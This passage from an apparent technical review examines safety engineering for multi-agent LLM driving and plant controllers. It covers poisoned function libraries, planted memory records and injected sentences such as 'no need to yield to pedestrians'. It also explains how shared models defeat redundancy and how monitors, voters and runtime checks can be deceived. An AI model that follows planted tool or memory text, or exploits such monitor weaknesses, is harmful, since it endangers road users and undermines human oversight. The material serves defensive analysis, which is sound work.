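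| Always require | An email to each attendee after a change | A collision check after each new path and before the car follows it |
| Allow without asking | The first notice to each attendee | A request for map data |
| Ask the user | Including private information | Adding a new tool while the car is parked |

To apply the rules, the program needs information on what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. Doshi and colleagues propose extending the Model Context Protocol to make tools declare this in labels.

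The labels are the weak point if a library is poisoned, because an attacker who can write a tool's description can probably write its label too. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that labels are easier to trust for a company's own tools than for tools from an open market, where they suggest using trusted vendors or certification.

Data with a correct label can still be false. If someone fools an approved detector's sensor and the detector reports an empty road, the flow of data breaks no rule. But if the detector carried the label "untrusted", a strict rule would have to reject the whole plan in every cycle, because the detector's result would be in the prompt for every later step.

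Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the calendar agent, using Alloy, a tool that searches all sequences of steps up to a set length for a violation. Alloy quickly found a leak when the model lacked the rules but none once they were added, and useful sequences were still possible. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent, but the researchers leave the program that would intercept real tool calls to future work. They also say that agents in safety-critical settings may warrant very little autonomy or none.

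Rules applied to each agent separately may not protect a group of agents. CaMeL is a defence that controls data flow in a single agent, but according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), its guarantee no longer holds when one agent calls another as a tool.

### Cascading failures and common causes

Agent-Driver's control structure shows the reasoning and planning agents as two separate boxes, and STPA does not require the analyst to record that both run on GPT-3.5. Analysts look for this kind of link in dependent failure analysis, which is part of ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles.

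ISO 26262 recognises two kinds of dependent failure, as exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* explains. In a cascading failure, a fault in one element makes another fail. In a common cause failure, a single cause makes several elements fail, even if they never communicate. Freedom from interference covers only the first kind, and means the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety Critical IP and SoCs* says that engineers can claim independence only after ruling out both kinds.

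Independence matters most when designers split a safety requirement between two elements. ISO 26262 assigns each requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the least demanding to D for the most. If two sufficiently independent elements can each meet the requirement, designers may develop them to lower levels than a single element would need. Without that independence, each element inherits the original level, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). Part 9 of the standard, which ISO lists as due for revision, covers this splitting and the analysis of dependent failures (ISO, 2018).

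Suppose a designer divides the requirement "the car must stop for obstacles" between a planning agent and a reviewing agent that share a base model and function library. If the reviewer reads the planner's explanation, a false statement could cascade from one to the other. Giving the reviewer only the tool results prevents the planner from interfering with it, but an altered detector in the shared library would still show both agents an empty road, and a sentence that deceives one would probably deceive the other. The split is therefore invalid, and each agent would have to meet the original ASIL alone.

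The same analysis applies to each shared resource:

| Shared resource | How a failure could cascade | How one cause could defeat several agents | What independence would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function library | The perception agent passes a false result to the planner | The planner and reviewer call the same altered detector | Separate tools, suppliers and sensor data |
| Memory | One agent writes a false claim and another reads it later | A poisoned scene misleads every agent that retrieves it | Separate stores with no common writer |
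| Prompt | One agent's wrong conclusion becomes the next agent's input | An injected sentence reaches every agent that uses the prompt | Separate calls with separately gathered inputs |
| Underlying model | No route, because the model carries nothing from one call to another | One wording deceives every agent, or one update changes them all | A different model, or a component without one |

The last row is easy to overlook because a shared model creates no cascading failure by itself. An analyst who checked only for freedom from interference could therefore approve two agents that fail on exactly the same inputs.

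In the kitchen tests on LLaMAR, separate model calls largely stopped the cascade from Alice to Bob but gave no protection when both robots received the false notice.

VDA describes a procedure for finding common causes of failure. A team maps the functions and their links, then asks "what if" questions, such as what would happen if a shared sensor provided faulty data. The team does this for the vehicle's electronics, the software architecture, the development process and the development tools. Examining the development process would show, for instance, that Agent-Driver's separately fine-tuned planner started as a copy of the model behind the other agents.

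VDA warns that the procedure is time-consuming and depends partly on judgement if nobody has documented all the dependencies. The procedure may also miss causes that arise only at runtime. One example is a memory that agents fill as they work, because its contents do not exist when the team maps the dependencies.

A poisoned library also does not fit neatly into any of the standards' usual categories. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and ISO states that Part 9 does not address a system's nominal performance. After the attack, Agent-Driver's agents process the false result as they would a true one. VDA lists separate methods for unsafe behaviour without a malfunction and for security threats, so three teams could each assume that another is responsible for the library.

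### What a common cause does to the numbers

Engineers often use the beta factor to estimate how much a common cause weakens a redundant design. A channel is one of several parallel ways of carrying out the same safety task, and β is the share of a channel's failures that have a common cause. If each of two channels fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is approximately

P(both) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

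The first term is the chance that a common cause defeats both channels at once, and the second is the chance that they fail at the same time from separate causes.

Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 uses, so p = 0.001. If the channels are independent, β is zero and both fail together with probability 0.001² = 0.000001, or once in a million uses. If 10% of failures have a common cause, β is 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. The channels then fail together about once in 10,000 uses, about a hundred times as often as independent channels would.

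| β | Probability that both channels fail | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 uses |
| 0.5% | 0.000006 | 170,000 uses |
| 5% | 0.000051 | 20,000 uses |
| 10% | 0.000101 | 10,000 uses |
| 46% | 0.000460 | 2,200 uses |
| 100% | 0.001 | 1,000 uses |

A third channel barely helps. With β at 10%, it nearly eliminates the second term, but the common cause still makes all three channels fail once in 10,000 uses. Adding reviewers that run on the same model has the same limit.

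*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied the beta factor to language-model agents. Three agents, each using a different model, read the official hazard codes of nine chemicals from saved web pages, ten times per chemical, and a program kept every code that a majority reported. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 87, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 90. The majority vote failed once in 90 runs, so it protected against the weaker models' errors but did not improve on GPT-5-mini alone.

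The vote also adds a component that can fail. If θ_V is the probability that the voter fails and Φ the probability that at least two agents fail, the system fails with probability

θ_V + (1 − θ_V)Φ

The system's failure probability cannot fall below the voter's own failure probability, θ_V, however many agents there are. In the study's calculations, a voter that failed in 5% of uses would largely cancel the advantage that voting has over the middle model. An attacker would have good reason to target the voter, since altering it makes the three agents irrelevant.

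Tunctürk and colleagues varied the common-cause share from 0 to 100% instead of measuring it, which raised the upper estimate of the system's failure rate only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The increase was small because their formula applies the share to the failure rate of the best agent, which was already very low, whereas most of the estimated system failures came from the two weaker agents failing together. The result therefore does not show that common causes hardly matter. All three agents also read the same saved page, so a false page could have caused all of them to fail, but the test did not include one.

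### When the common cause is an attacker

The beta factor describes failures that occur at some average rate, and an attack has no such rate. Someone who alters a shared detector creates a cause that may defeat both channels whenever it is active, rather than making a 10% common cause slightly more likely.

To include the attack, one could write

P(both) = as + (1 − a) × 0.0001

where a is the probability that an attacker has altered the shared tool and s the probability that the altered tool defeats both channels. With a at 0.001 and s at 0.8, both channels fail about nine times in 10,000 uses. But nobody knows a, and it may change overnight when someone publishes a method. Once the attacker has succeeded, a is 1 and the result is 0.8. The same altered library could reach every car in a fleet on the same day, and a probability for one car doesn't show this.

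This objection is right about the numerical probability. Even for accidents, it would be little more than a guess because, as VDA notes, software functions have no statistically sound failure probabilities. A report that gave the risk of a poisoned library as 0.0001 would be misleading.

The method is still useful even if nobody believes the resulting percentage, because engineers choose a value for β by working through a structured checklist of what the channels have in common. For two agents in Agent-Driver, the list would include the base model, the library, the perception modules and the memory. These are also the places where a single change by an attacker would have the widest effect.

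Ranking the entries by their accidental failure rates could be dangerous, though, because a carefully tested library may almost never fail by itself, and so receive a tiny β, yet still be the most attractive target. For security, it makes more sense to assume that an attacker controls each shared item in turn and to check whether the car would still stop.

### Grading how independent a checker is

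ISO 26262 requires sufficient independence, but designers of LLM agents have few ways to express how independent their components are. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the audited agent, and how easily someone could alter the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

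The grade for shared components is the most relevant to controllers:

| Grade | What the checker shares with the agent it checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | The same model and version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting |
| 2 | A different model family, vendor and set of tools, with at most a shared cloud service |
| 3 | No trained component in common, and a separate source of data |

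If a supplier doesn't disclose what its system is built on, the grade cannot exceed 1.

Ghanem and Al-Bander designed the scale for auditors, but it also fits checkers inside a controller. The safety adviser in the simulated nuclear control room ran on the same model as the operators it reviewed, so it would score at or near 0. SafeCoop's defence agents, which used GPT-4.1 to protect cars driven by GPT-4.1-mini, would probably score 1.

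A fixed rule contains no model, so its grade depends on where it gets its data. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a rule-based checker inherits the faults of any connector it shares with the agent. Agent-Driver's collision check inherits faults in the occupancy grid this way, and the voltage check that Xia defeated inherited faults in the power-grid estimate. If the same person writes the rule and configures the agent, both may also contain the same misunderstanding, which would not appear in any software inventory.

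To relate the grades to numbers, Ghanem and Al-Bander use earlier research in which nine language models from seven families judged the quality of texts. If n judges have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The nine were worth about two, which implies a ρ of about 0.44 and, in the beta-factor model, a β of about 0.46. For diverse programmable electronics, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 expects a β between 0.005 and 0.05. If the comparison holds, buying models from different vendors achieves far less independence than engineers expect from diverse hardware.

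That assumption is doubtful, because the judges rated texts and did not control anything. Ghanem and Al-Bander also note that 0.46 is an upper bound, because models can make the same mistakes on hard cases without sharing any component, and agreement between pairs can't distinguish the two explanations. Their result gives reason to distrust claims of independence based only on vendor names, but engineers should not use 0.46 in a calculation for a car.

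The paper also calculates how often different audits would catch and report a fault that the agent had missed. For faults that leave a record in ordinary logs, an internal team using the same model family would do so 5.9% of the time. An external audit with a different model, fixed rules and tamper-proof records would do so 77.3% of the time, even for the hardest type of fault. These percentages follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, so they do not measure how any real audit performs.

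Their calculations also show that a checker with a lower overall grade can catch more of the hardest faults. An internal team with a different model and excellent evidence gets an overall 1 but catches 51.6% of these faults, while an audit with a 2 in all three categories gets an overall 2 and catches 45.8%. A designer comparing two checkers should therefore look at the grade in each category.

### Risk analysis for agents under one owner

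The broadest guide to this subject is *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a Gradient Institute report supported by the Australian government. "Governed" means one organisation controls how all the agents are set up. That describes the agents inside one car, but not cars from different makers that exchange messages.

Reid and colleagues describe six ways in which a group of agents can fail even if each agent seems safe:

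- An error by one agent cascades through the others.
- Agents misunderstand one another or leave out information.
- Agents on similar models fail on the same inputs, which the guide calls monoculture collapse.
- Agents reinforce one another's mistakes until they agree.
- An agent misjudges what another one knows or intends to do.
- Agents pursue separate goals that conflict.

Monoculture collapse is another name for the common cause failure described in the previous sections. In the guide's invented example, five agents built on one base model check bank transactions for fraud. All five miss a new scheme whose wording the model misreads, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Reid and colleagues add that agents built on different base models may still share training data and design.

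To look for a monoculture, an analyst first compares the agents' base models, fine-tuning data and prompts, then measures how similar their answers are and how often they disagree. According to the guide, two agents may express the same idea in different words, so low similarity can give a false impression of diversity.

Answer similarity is also a poor measure for a controller whose agents do different jobs. A perception agent's function call and a planner's list of coordinates will never look alike, even if the same sentence causes both agents to fail. A more useful test would give all the agents the same altered input and count how often several fail together.

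Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, from simulation to limited use, so that early mistakes do little harm. They also advise retesting any agent after a software update. If four agents share a model, updating it means retesting all four and the connections between them.

The guide concentrates on unreliable agents and leaves out hostile settings and the severity of harm. It does suggest including a malfunctioning or hostile agent in a test, which engineers could adapt to cover a poisoned tool. But someone who followed the guide as written could thoroughly document how agents accidentally mislead one another without checking who can write to the function library.

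### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it can find | What it may miss | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Unsafe commands and their causes, even when every part works as designed | One model behind several boxes; how likely an attack is | Aviation and automated vehicles; frontier AI systems on paper |
| Rules on tools and data | Forbidden data flows and skipped steps | False data from an approved tool | A formal model of a calendar agent |
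| Dependent failure analysis | Shared parts behind apparent redundancy | Undocumented links and links that arise during use | Vehicle electronics; applied on paper to automated driving |
| Beta factor | How quickly redundancy loses its value | Deliberate attacks | Industrial hardware; agents that read chemical data |
| Independence grades | Checkers that share a model, tools or data with the agent | Faults that the checker was never designed to detect | Calculations with assumed values |
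| Guide for governed agents | Errors that agents pass on or have in common | Attackers and severity of harm | Invented business examples |

STPA and dependent failure analysis are the best combination because STPA traces a dangerous command back to the library, and dependent failure analysis shows which supposed safeguards rely on that same library. Methods that examine parts one at a time are weaker here. In HAZOP, for example, a team goes through a function's parameters and asks how each could deviate. VDA says this method detects risks that arise from components interacting only to a limited extent.

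None of these methods seems to have been tested in a published trial on a multi-agent LLM controller that drives a vehicle or runs a plant. STPA and dependent failure analysis have long track records with other systems, so there is good reason to expect them to help. The other proposals for LLM agents are at most a year or two old, and their examples come from office work, audits and documents.

The worked case above is also weak evidence, because it started from an attack that Long and Li had already published. Anyone who knows that the function library is the entry point will find it in the diagram. A fairer trial would give engineers the design of a controller whose weaknesses other researchers had found but not yet disclosed, then compare the engineers' findings with the researchers'.

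## Design measures that limit the harm

An attack through a poisoned tool must get into the function library, mislead an agent, spread to the others and produce a plan that the car carries out. Engineers can intervene at each stage. The easiest measure is to tell the agents in their prompts to be careful, but at least 78.7% of attacks still succeeded when Long and Li tested this. The measures in this section therefore work mostly outside the prompt.

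### Signed, reviewed and isolated tools

A digital signature shows who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The issuer creates the signature with a private key, and the recipient verifies it with the matching public key. *ETDI* (2025) applies digital signatures to tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol. The supplier signs a definition that contains the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version and permissions. The software that connects the agent to the tool verifies the signature and flags the tool as unverified if the signature is missing or invalid.

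Signing stops an attacker from editing a tool's description after the supplier has signed it, but it doesn't stop the supplier from changing the tool once customers rely on it. ETDI therefore also locks each version. According to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in the protocol, any functional change requires a new signature and a new approval. A registry stores the public keys, the signed definitions and a log of changes. A car that followed this scheme would load only the tool versions the carmaker had approved.

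A valid signature confirms where a function came from, but the function's description may still be misleading and its results false. Long and Li assume that the attacker has compromised an outside supplier. If the attacker can use the supplier's private key, or can insert a malicious function before the supplier signs a release, the signature will be valid.

A signature also protects only the data it covers. The definition that ETDI signs describes a tool but doesn't include its code, so a supplier could change what the tool does without changing the signed description. In Long and Li's attack, the code produced the false data. A carmaker would need to sign the code and description together and run the tool on the car's own computers, because it can't easily verify what code a remote server is running.

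Someone also has to review both the description and the code before approval. In Agent-Driver, the description influences which function the agent calls, though reviewers may treat it as harmless documentation. A strict rule would allow the description to state only inputs and outputs, with no example calls or recommendations. Agent-Driver's original library would break this rule because one of its entries contains an instruction to avoid a function.

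Carmakers could go further and have ordinary code, rather than the agent, call the object detector. A car needs to know about nearby objects in almost every planning cycle, so the code could call the same approved detector each time. This would add some unnecessary computation, but a tool's description could no longer lead the agent to use a different detector. The detector's own code is harder to review, since a malicious function might behave normally until the car reaches a certain place, and replaying recorded scenes might not reveal it.

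Isolation limits what a malicious tool can do if it gets through the review. Each tool runs in a separate process that receives only the data it needs and cannot write to the memory or to other tools. A malicious map function could not then replace the collision check. But the controller still relies on the detector's output, so a malicious detector can report an empty road even when isolated. Isolation also adds some delay, because software has to copy large amounts of camera and lidar data between processes. Nobody seems to have tested signed or isolated tools in an LLM driving controller, so the case for them rests on how they work.

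### Limits on permissions and untrusted data

Under the principle of least privilege, each agent has only the permissions its job requires. A perception agent might be allowed to call detectors but not to write to long-term memory. An attacker who misled it could cause a false report on the current trip but could not plant a false scene for later trips. Giving each of LLaMAR's robots its own model call applied the same idea and largely stopped the attack from spreading between robots.

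Permissions for single actions are not enough, because allowed actions can be harmful in combination. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and publish their contents. The researchers' data labels could prevent this if software kept them attached to the data at every step.

Labels are hard to maintain because a language model mixes everything in its prompt. Doshi and colleagues mention research on tracking which inputs influenced an output and on replacing data with placeholders so that the model doesn't see it. A placeholder works well for an email that an agent only has to forward, but it is of little use for a pedestrian's position, which the planner has to know.

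The same difficulty affects defences against prompt injection more generally. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defences and tested eight of the defences. None protected the agent reliably while keeping it useful and fast. Defences that controlled the agent's actions either used up to three times as much computation as an undefended agent or refused so early that the agent could not finish complex tasks. Text filters used less computation but failed against sophisticated attacks.

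Wang and colleagues also found that many defences had looked effective because the usual tests specify the whole task in the user's prompt. An agent can pass these tests while ignoring most of what it reads as it works. In driving, however, nearly every decision depends on what the car has just perceived, so a planner that resisted injection by ignoring its surroundings could not drive.

A practical compromise is to restrict messages between agents to a fixed format. If the perception agent can send only an object type, a position and a speed, it cannot pass on a planted sentence such as "no need to yield to pedestrians". A false position can still get through, as the altered sensor reports did in the drone experiments. The controller also loses some of the benefit of language, since the format may have no field for reporting a ball that suggests a child is about to follow.

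Memory needs protection for longer, because one false entry can affect many later decisions. *CyberLLM* (Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues, 2026) presents a team of LLM agents that finds and repairs security flaws in vehicle software. The system signs every memory record with a secret key and tags it with its source. A record can influence a decision only if both the signature and the source tag pass verification. Such a scheme would have blocked the 20 records planted in the *AgentPoison* study, unless the attacker had the key.

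Signed memory would not have helped in the simulated kitchen, because Alice's own Actor wrote the attacker's claim into the shared memory and the record would have carried a valid signature. CyberLLM's inspection of the system diagram is a useful addition because it flags any outside party with write access to the memory. Engineers could apply the same rule to a function library with almost no extra work.

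### Redundant sensors, different models and voting

If false data reaches an agent, a second source may contradict it. The second source has to be of a different kind to avoid a common cause failure. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) note that different algorithms or types of sensor are less likely to fail together than copies of one learned component.

Suppose three detectors each miss 1% of obstacles independently, and the car brakes if at least two report one. Without an attack, the car misses about 0.03% of obstacles. If an attacker makes one detector always report a clear lane, the other two must both detect an obstacle for the car to brake, and it misses about 2%. This is 67 times as many, but the car still brakes for the other 98%. If two of the detectors are functions in the same poisoned library, the attacker can make both report a clear lane, and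 the car never brakes.

The voting rule also determines which attack is easier. If a car has two sources and brakes when either reports an obstacle, it rarely misses one, but an attacker who controls one source can stop the car. Requiring both sources to agree makes false stops harder to cause, but lets the same attacker keep the car from braking for a real obstacle. A third source reduces this conflict but requires more hardware and computation.

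Software must also compare the sources before it merges them. Eslami and Yu point out that when sensors disagree, the merging step may let one dominate and produce a consistent but wrong scene. The agents then have no sign of the disagreement. Eslami and Yu recommend comparing sensor readings with one another, with earlier readings and with a map.

The best evidence that an independent data source limits harm comes from Xia's power-grid experiment. Meter readings outside the attacker's control helped block most unsafe requests, but they also led to more safe requests being rejected. Using several language models provides weaker redundancy, because they would all rely on the same false detection if they had no other source.

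Voting on plans is harder than voting on obstacles. If one planner steers left around a parked lorry and another steers right, both may be correct, but the average of their paths would hit the lorry. The system therefore has to select one complete plan. It also has to wait for the slowest planner or decide without it.

### Monitors built from language models

Another model can check a plan for errors that fixed rules would miss, as SafeCoop's message filter and HUDSON do. Several automotive proposals from 2026 combine language models with rules.

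*GuardAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for driving models that accept images. Perception software turns the camera image into true-or-false statements, for example that a bicycle is approaching in front. Rules convert these statements into constraints, such as a requirement to slow down or stop. GuardAD also uses evidence from the previous four time steps, so it can react to a hazard that develops gradually. If the driving model proposes an action that breaks a constraint, GPT-4o puts the constraint into words, and the software adds this text to the prompt and queries the model again.

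The researchers tested it on scenes from real accidents, using language models to judge whether each answer would lead to an accident. According to the GPT judge, GuardAD reduced the accident rate for all three driving models:

| Driving model | Accident rate without GuardAD | With GuardAD |
|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | 64.13% | 35.61% |
| Dolphins | 89.33% | 32.50% |
| EM-VLM4AD | 53.92% | 43.05% |

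GPT-4o also writes GuardAD's warnings, so a GPT judge might be biased towards answers that follow them. A Qwen model used as a second judge also found fewer accidents for all three models, which makes this bias a less likely explanation.

Results from driving are more modest. In CARLA, the share of routes that DriveLM completed successfully rose from 8.46% to 12.32%, which the paper reports as a 45.60% improvement. In another test, a person drove a real vehicle connected to a simulator, and the models later processed the recorded observations. Collisions fell from 13 of 20 trials to 8 of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2 by Fisher's exact test).

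Zhang and colleagues also ran three attacks on DriveLM. The accident rate was 81–83% without a safeguard and 51–53% with GuardAD. But the paper lists 15 accident rates under attack, for five configurations and three attacks, and each differs from the matching rate without an attack by a whole number of percentage points. This would almost never happen by chance with averages of ten runs. Until someone explains the pattern, these figures are poor evidence that GuardAD resists attacks.

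GuardAD's rules are independent of the driving model, but the model that chose the unsafe action also chooses its replacement and may ignore the added warning. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the rules produce no constraint. GuardAD raised DriveLM's average response time from 1.36 to 1.77 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 6 m in the additional 0.41 seconds.

CyberLLM limits its language-model judge more strictly. Fixed rules first test whether an action suits the objective, and a separate model call then judges the same question. The action can go ahead only if

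rules approve AND judge approves

An attacker who deceives the judge therefore can't get a forbidden action approved, but could still block a legitimate one. Two other fixed rules check that the inputs came from authorised sources and that the action writes only to trusted destinations.

Petrovic and colleagues argue that the separate judge remains uncompromised even if an attacker subverts the other agents. This is true only if the judge's input is clean, and that input includes the context of the proposed action. The judge may also use the same model as the other agents and fail on the same wording. The decision agent also defaults to taking no action if its reply is malformed, so an attacker who could garble the reply might prevent a needed repair.

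The main benchmark for CyberLLM measures how well it finds flaws in code. The rules alone found 16 of 47 planted flaws, and the rules and GPT-4o together found 33, with no false alarms in two clean files. This result is useful for software testing but doesn't show how the guard would perform against an attacker who manipulates the agents.

Even an accurate monitor can fail against a persistent attacker, who may need only one success, as Doshi and colleagues stress. If a monitor has a 95% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

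Eslami and Yu would allow a monitoring agent only with narrow authority and its own isolated memory and tools. It could pass warnings to the deterministic safety check but never overrule it. If the monitor stopped responding, the car would continue with the deterministic check alone or fall back on cautious defaults. A deceived monitor might still let a misleading plan through, but it could not switch off the deterministic check, which is the last protection against a crash.

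### A simple controller that can take over

That last protection is part of an older idea called the Simplex architecture, or more generally runtime assurance. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller normally drives but is not guaranteed to be safe. A second, safe controller is simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly. A monitor decides which of the two is in charge.

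Engineers first used the design to test new controllers on critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for systems whose learned parts are too complex to verify fully. In a multi-agent LLM controller, all the agents and everything they share would count as the high-performance part. The design therefore limits what can happen when a shared resource is compromised, but does not protect the resource itself.

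Industrial systems can also separate proposing an action from approving it. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a language model proposes an action for an industrial plant, and an independent evaluator decides whether the action is admissible and, if not, reports the first test it failed. The benchmark is for evaluating models and is not a certified protection system.

The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. With half a second of delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 50 km/h needs 23 m to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels another 1.4 m between checks. The monitor must therefore make the switch when the distance to an obstacle falls to about 24.4 m, whatever the agents plan.

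### Why an acceleration limit is not enough

A simpler monitor might test only whether a plan accelerates or brakes too hard. Suppose a poisoned plan puts the car 10 m away from where a careful driver would be after three seconds. If the difference in acceleration is constant, its size is

a = 2d/t² = 2 × 10 / 3² ≈ 2.2 m/s²

A driver slowing for a red light could easily brake at this rate. A limit low enough to catch the deviation would also forbid emergency braking.

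Long and Li's error of 10.52 m on Agent-Driver is an average over the three seconds, so the final error was probably larger. If the error grew with the square of time, it would have reached roughly 20 to 25 m at the end. That requires a difference in acceleration of about 4.5 to 5.6 m/s², which is hard braking but less than the 6 m/s² that the safe controller uses.

The more dangerous case involves no acceleration. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, 45 m from a stationary obstacle. A careful driver would brake at 2.2 m/s² and stop just in time. The poisoned tool reports a clear lane, so the planning agent holds its speed, which stays within every acceleration limit. After three seconds, the car is 10 m ahead of where the careful driver would be and about 3 m from the obstacle, still travelling at 50 km/h.

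A collision check that tests only for overlap between the car and an obstacle could also miss this, because the three-second plan ends just short of the obstacle. A check on stopping distance would take control about 1.5 seconds after the start, when the obstacle is 24.4 m away, but only if its input data include the obstacle.

| Attack | Acceleration limit | Stopping check using the poisoned tool | Stopping check with its own lidar detector |
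|---|---|---|---|
| Tool hides an obstacle | Passes the plan | Passes the plan | Brakes in time |
| Tool invents an obstacle and the planner brakes moderately | Passes the plan | Passes the plan | Passes the plan |
| Planted memory lowers the target speed | Passes the plan | Passes the plan | Passes the plan |
| False lidar echo in an empty lane | Passes the plan | No effect unless the tool uses the lidar | Brakes needlessly |

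### Giving the check its own view of the road

Bansal and colleagues build on Perception Simplex, an earlier design whose check uses a separate lidar detector without machine learning. Geometry determines which obstacles this detector is certain to find. An obstacle at distance x is within the guarantee if its height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The car must drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain.

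If k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 m, for example (both values are invented), the detector is certain to find an obstacle 1 m high from 40 m away. With the same delay and braking as before, the car could safely drive at about 69 km/h. For an obstacle half a metre high, the distance falls to 15 m, so a car relying on the guarantee could drive at only about 39 km/h.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the check loses its guarantee if it uses data from a stage that also feeds the detector it is supposed to back up. Let f₁ be the probability that a fault in the main detector reaches the planner, and f₃ the probability that a fault in the earlier stage also misleads the check. When both the earlier stage and the main detector are faulty, the probability of a dangerous plan rises from zero to

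f₁ × f₃

With f₁ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, it would be 45%. An attacker who controls the earlier stage can choose a false result that deceives both, raising the figure to nearly 100%. Agent-Driver's collision check has this weakness.

Their new design lets the check use one learned output, the position of the lanes, so that it doesn't brake for obstacles outside the car's own lane. They consider this safe because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's results. But in their CARLA tests, one neural network did both, so one cause could corrupt both. Their guarantee excludes such double failures, which is reasonable for rare accidental faults, but causing one might be an attacker's obvious goal.

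The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work correctly and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a crossing pedestrian. Bansal and colleagues ran the CARLA tests without other traffic. The design offers strong protection against a poisoned detector that hides a parked car, but its protection on a busy city street is much less certain.

### Plans that are safe and wrong

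A deterministic check can limit physical danger without any knowledge of the attack, whether a false tool, a planted memory or a forged message caused the dangerous plan. It also needs little computation, so it can act while slower tests are still running. Eslami and Yu consider it essential for this reason.

However, a plan can be wrong without creating an immediate risk of collision. In Eslami and Yu's trials, false information lowered target speeds, and the resulting plans passed the check. A car that follows such a plan has plenty of room to stop, so a better obstacle detector would not change the outcome.

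*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a test of whether a command still allows the car to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. This could catch a false detour that makes the trip impossible to complete. It would probably miss a detour that only wastes ten minutes, and it can't help if the attacker has changed the mission itself. A record of the destination that the agents cannot edit would partly protect against such a change.

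A better check could also catch some of the lowered speeds by comparing the target speed with the speed limit on a stored map and with the speed of nearby vehicles measured by radar. A plan to drive at 36 km/h on a motorway where traffic is moving at 90 km/h would then need a reason that the check could confirm, such as an obstacle or a queue. But a stored map may not include today's roadworks, and a mechanical fault can justify driving slowly. Forcing the car to speed up would create a new danger, so the safest response might be to alert the driver or a remote operator.

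### Needless stops

A strict check also causes unnecessary stops. If it runs ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, one false detection per million runs would cause an emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day, that would be about 360 stops a day, each risking a rear-end collision.

Perception Simplex is especially prone to this because it treats its whole field of view as the car's own lane and can respond only with a full stop. Bansal and colleagues reduce the problem in two ways. For an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, the check only releases the accelerator. If a plan breaks a safety limit, the check can send the limit back to the planner for a new plan, and it brakes only if the new plan is also unsafe. A slow language model may not have time to produce a second plan.

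Zhang and colleagues measured a similar trade-off on DriveLM. A version of GuardAD that responded to every violation by forcing a cautious action, such as stopping, had an accident rate of 28.74%, versus 35.61% for the standard version. But its driving performance score was 38.16%, compared with 52.21% for the standard version and 42.42% for the model with no safeguard.

An attacker can trigger these stops deliberately. A false lidar echo in an empty lane might be enough, and the attacker would not need access to any agent. Eslami and Yu describe a related risk. If a car reduces its agents' independence when it detects a threat, an attacker could fake a threat to degrade the service.

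Requiring three detections in a row would remove most random errors. At ten checks a second, it would delay braking by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m. It would not stop an attacker who could maintain the false echo for a full second. A second type of sensor could expose the echo, but if the car ignored every obstacle that only one sensor detected, an attacker could hide a real obstacle by blinding the other sensor. Designers could instead make the car slow gently when only one sensor detects a distant obstacle, and brake hard when both detect it or when it is too close to wait for confirmation.

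## Standards, regulation and the safety case

In Europe, Japan and many other markets, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before a carmaker can sell it. UN regulations set many of the conditions for approval. Standards from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describe methods that engineers can use to meet these conditions, and are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Most of these texts predate cars controlled by language-model agents, so carmakers have to work out how to apply them to a function library or memory that the agents share.

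### Hazards that need no fault

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers systems that work as built but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian at dusk. The manufacturer must look for such weaknesses and the conditions that expose them, and test for hazards nobody has thought of.

ISO 21448 applies well to accidental errors in an agent's memory. If Agent-Driver's memory search returned a poorly matched scene that led to a dangerous plan, no component would have failed, and the standard would apply. But ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so if an attacker had planted the same scene, the maker would have to address it under a different standard, even though the car would behave identically.

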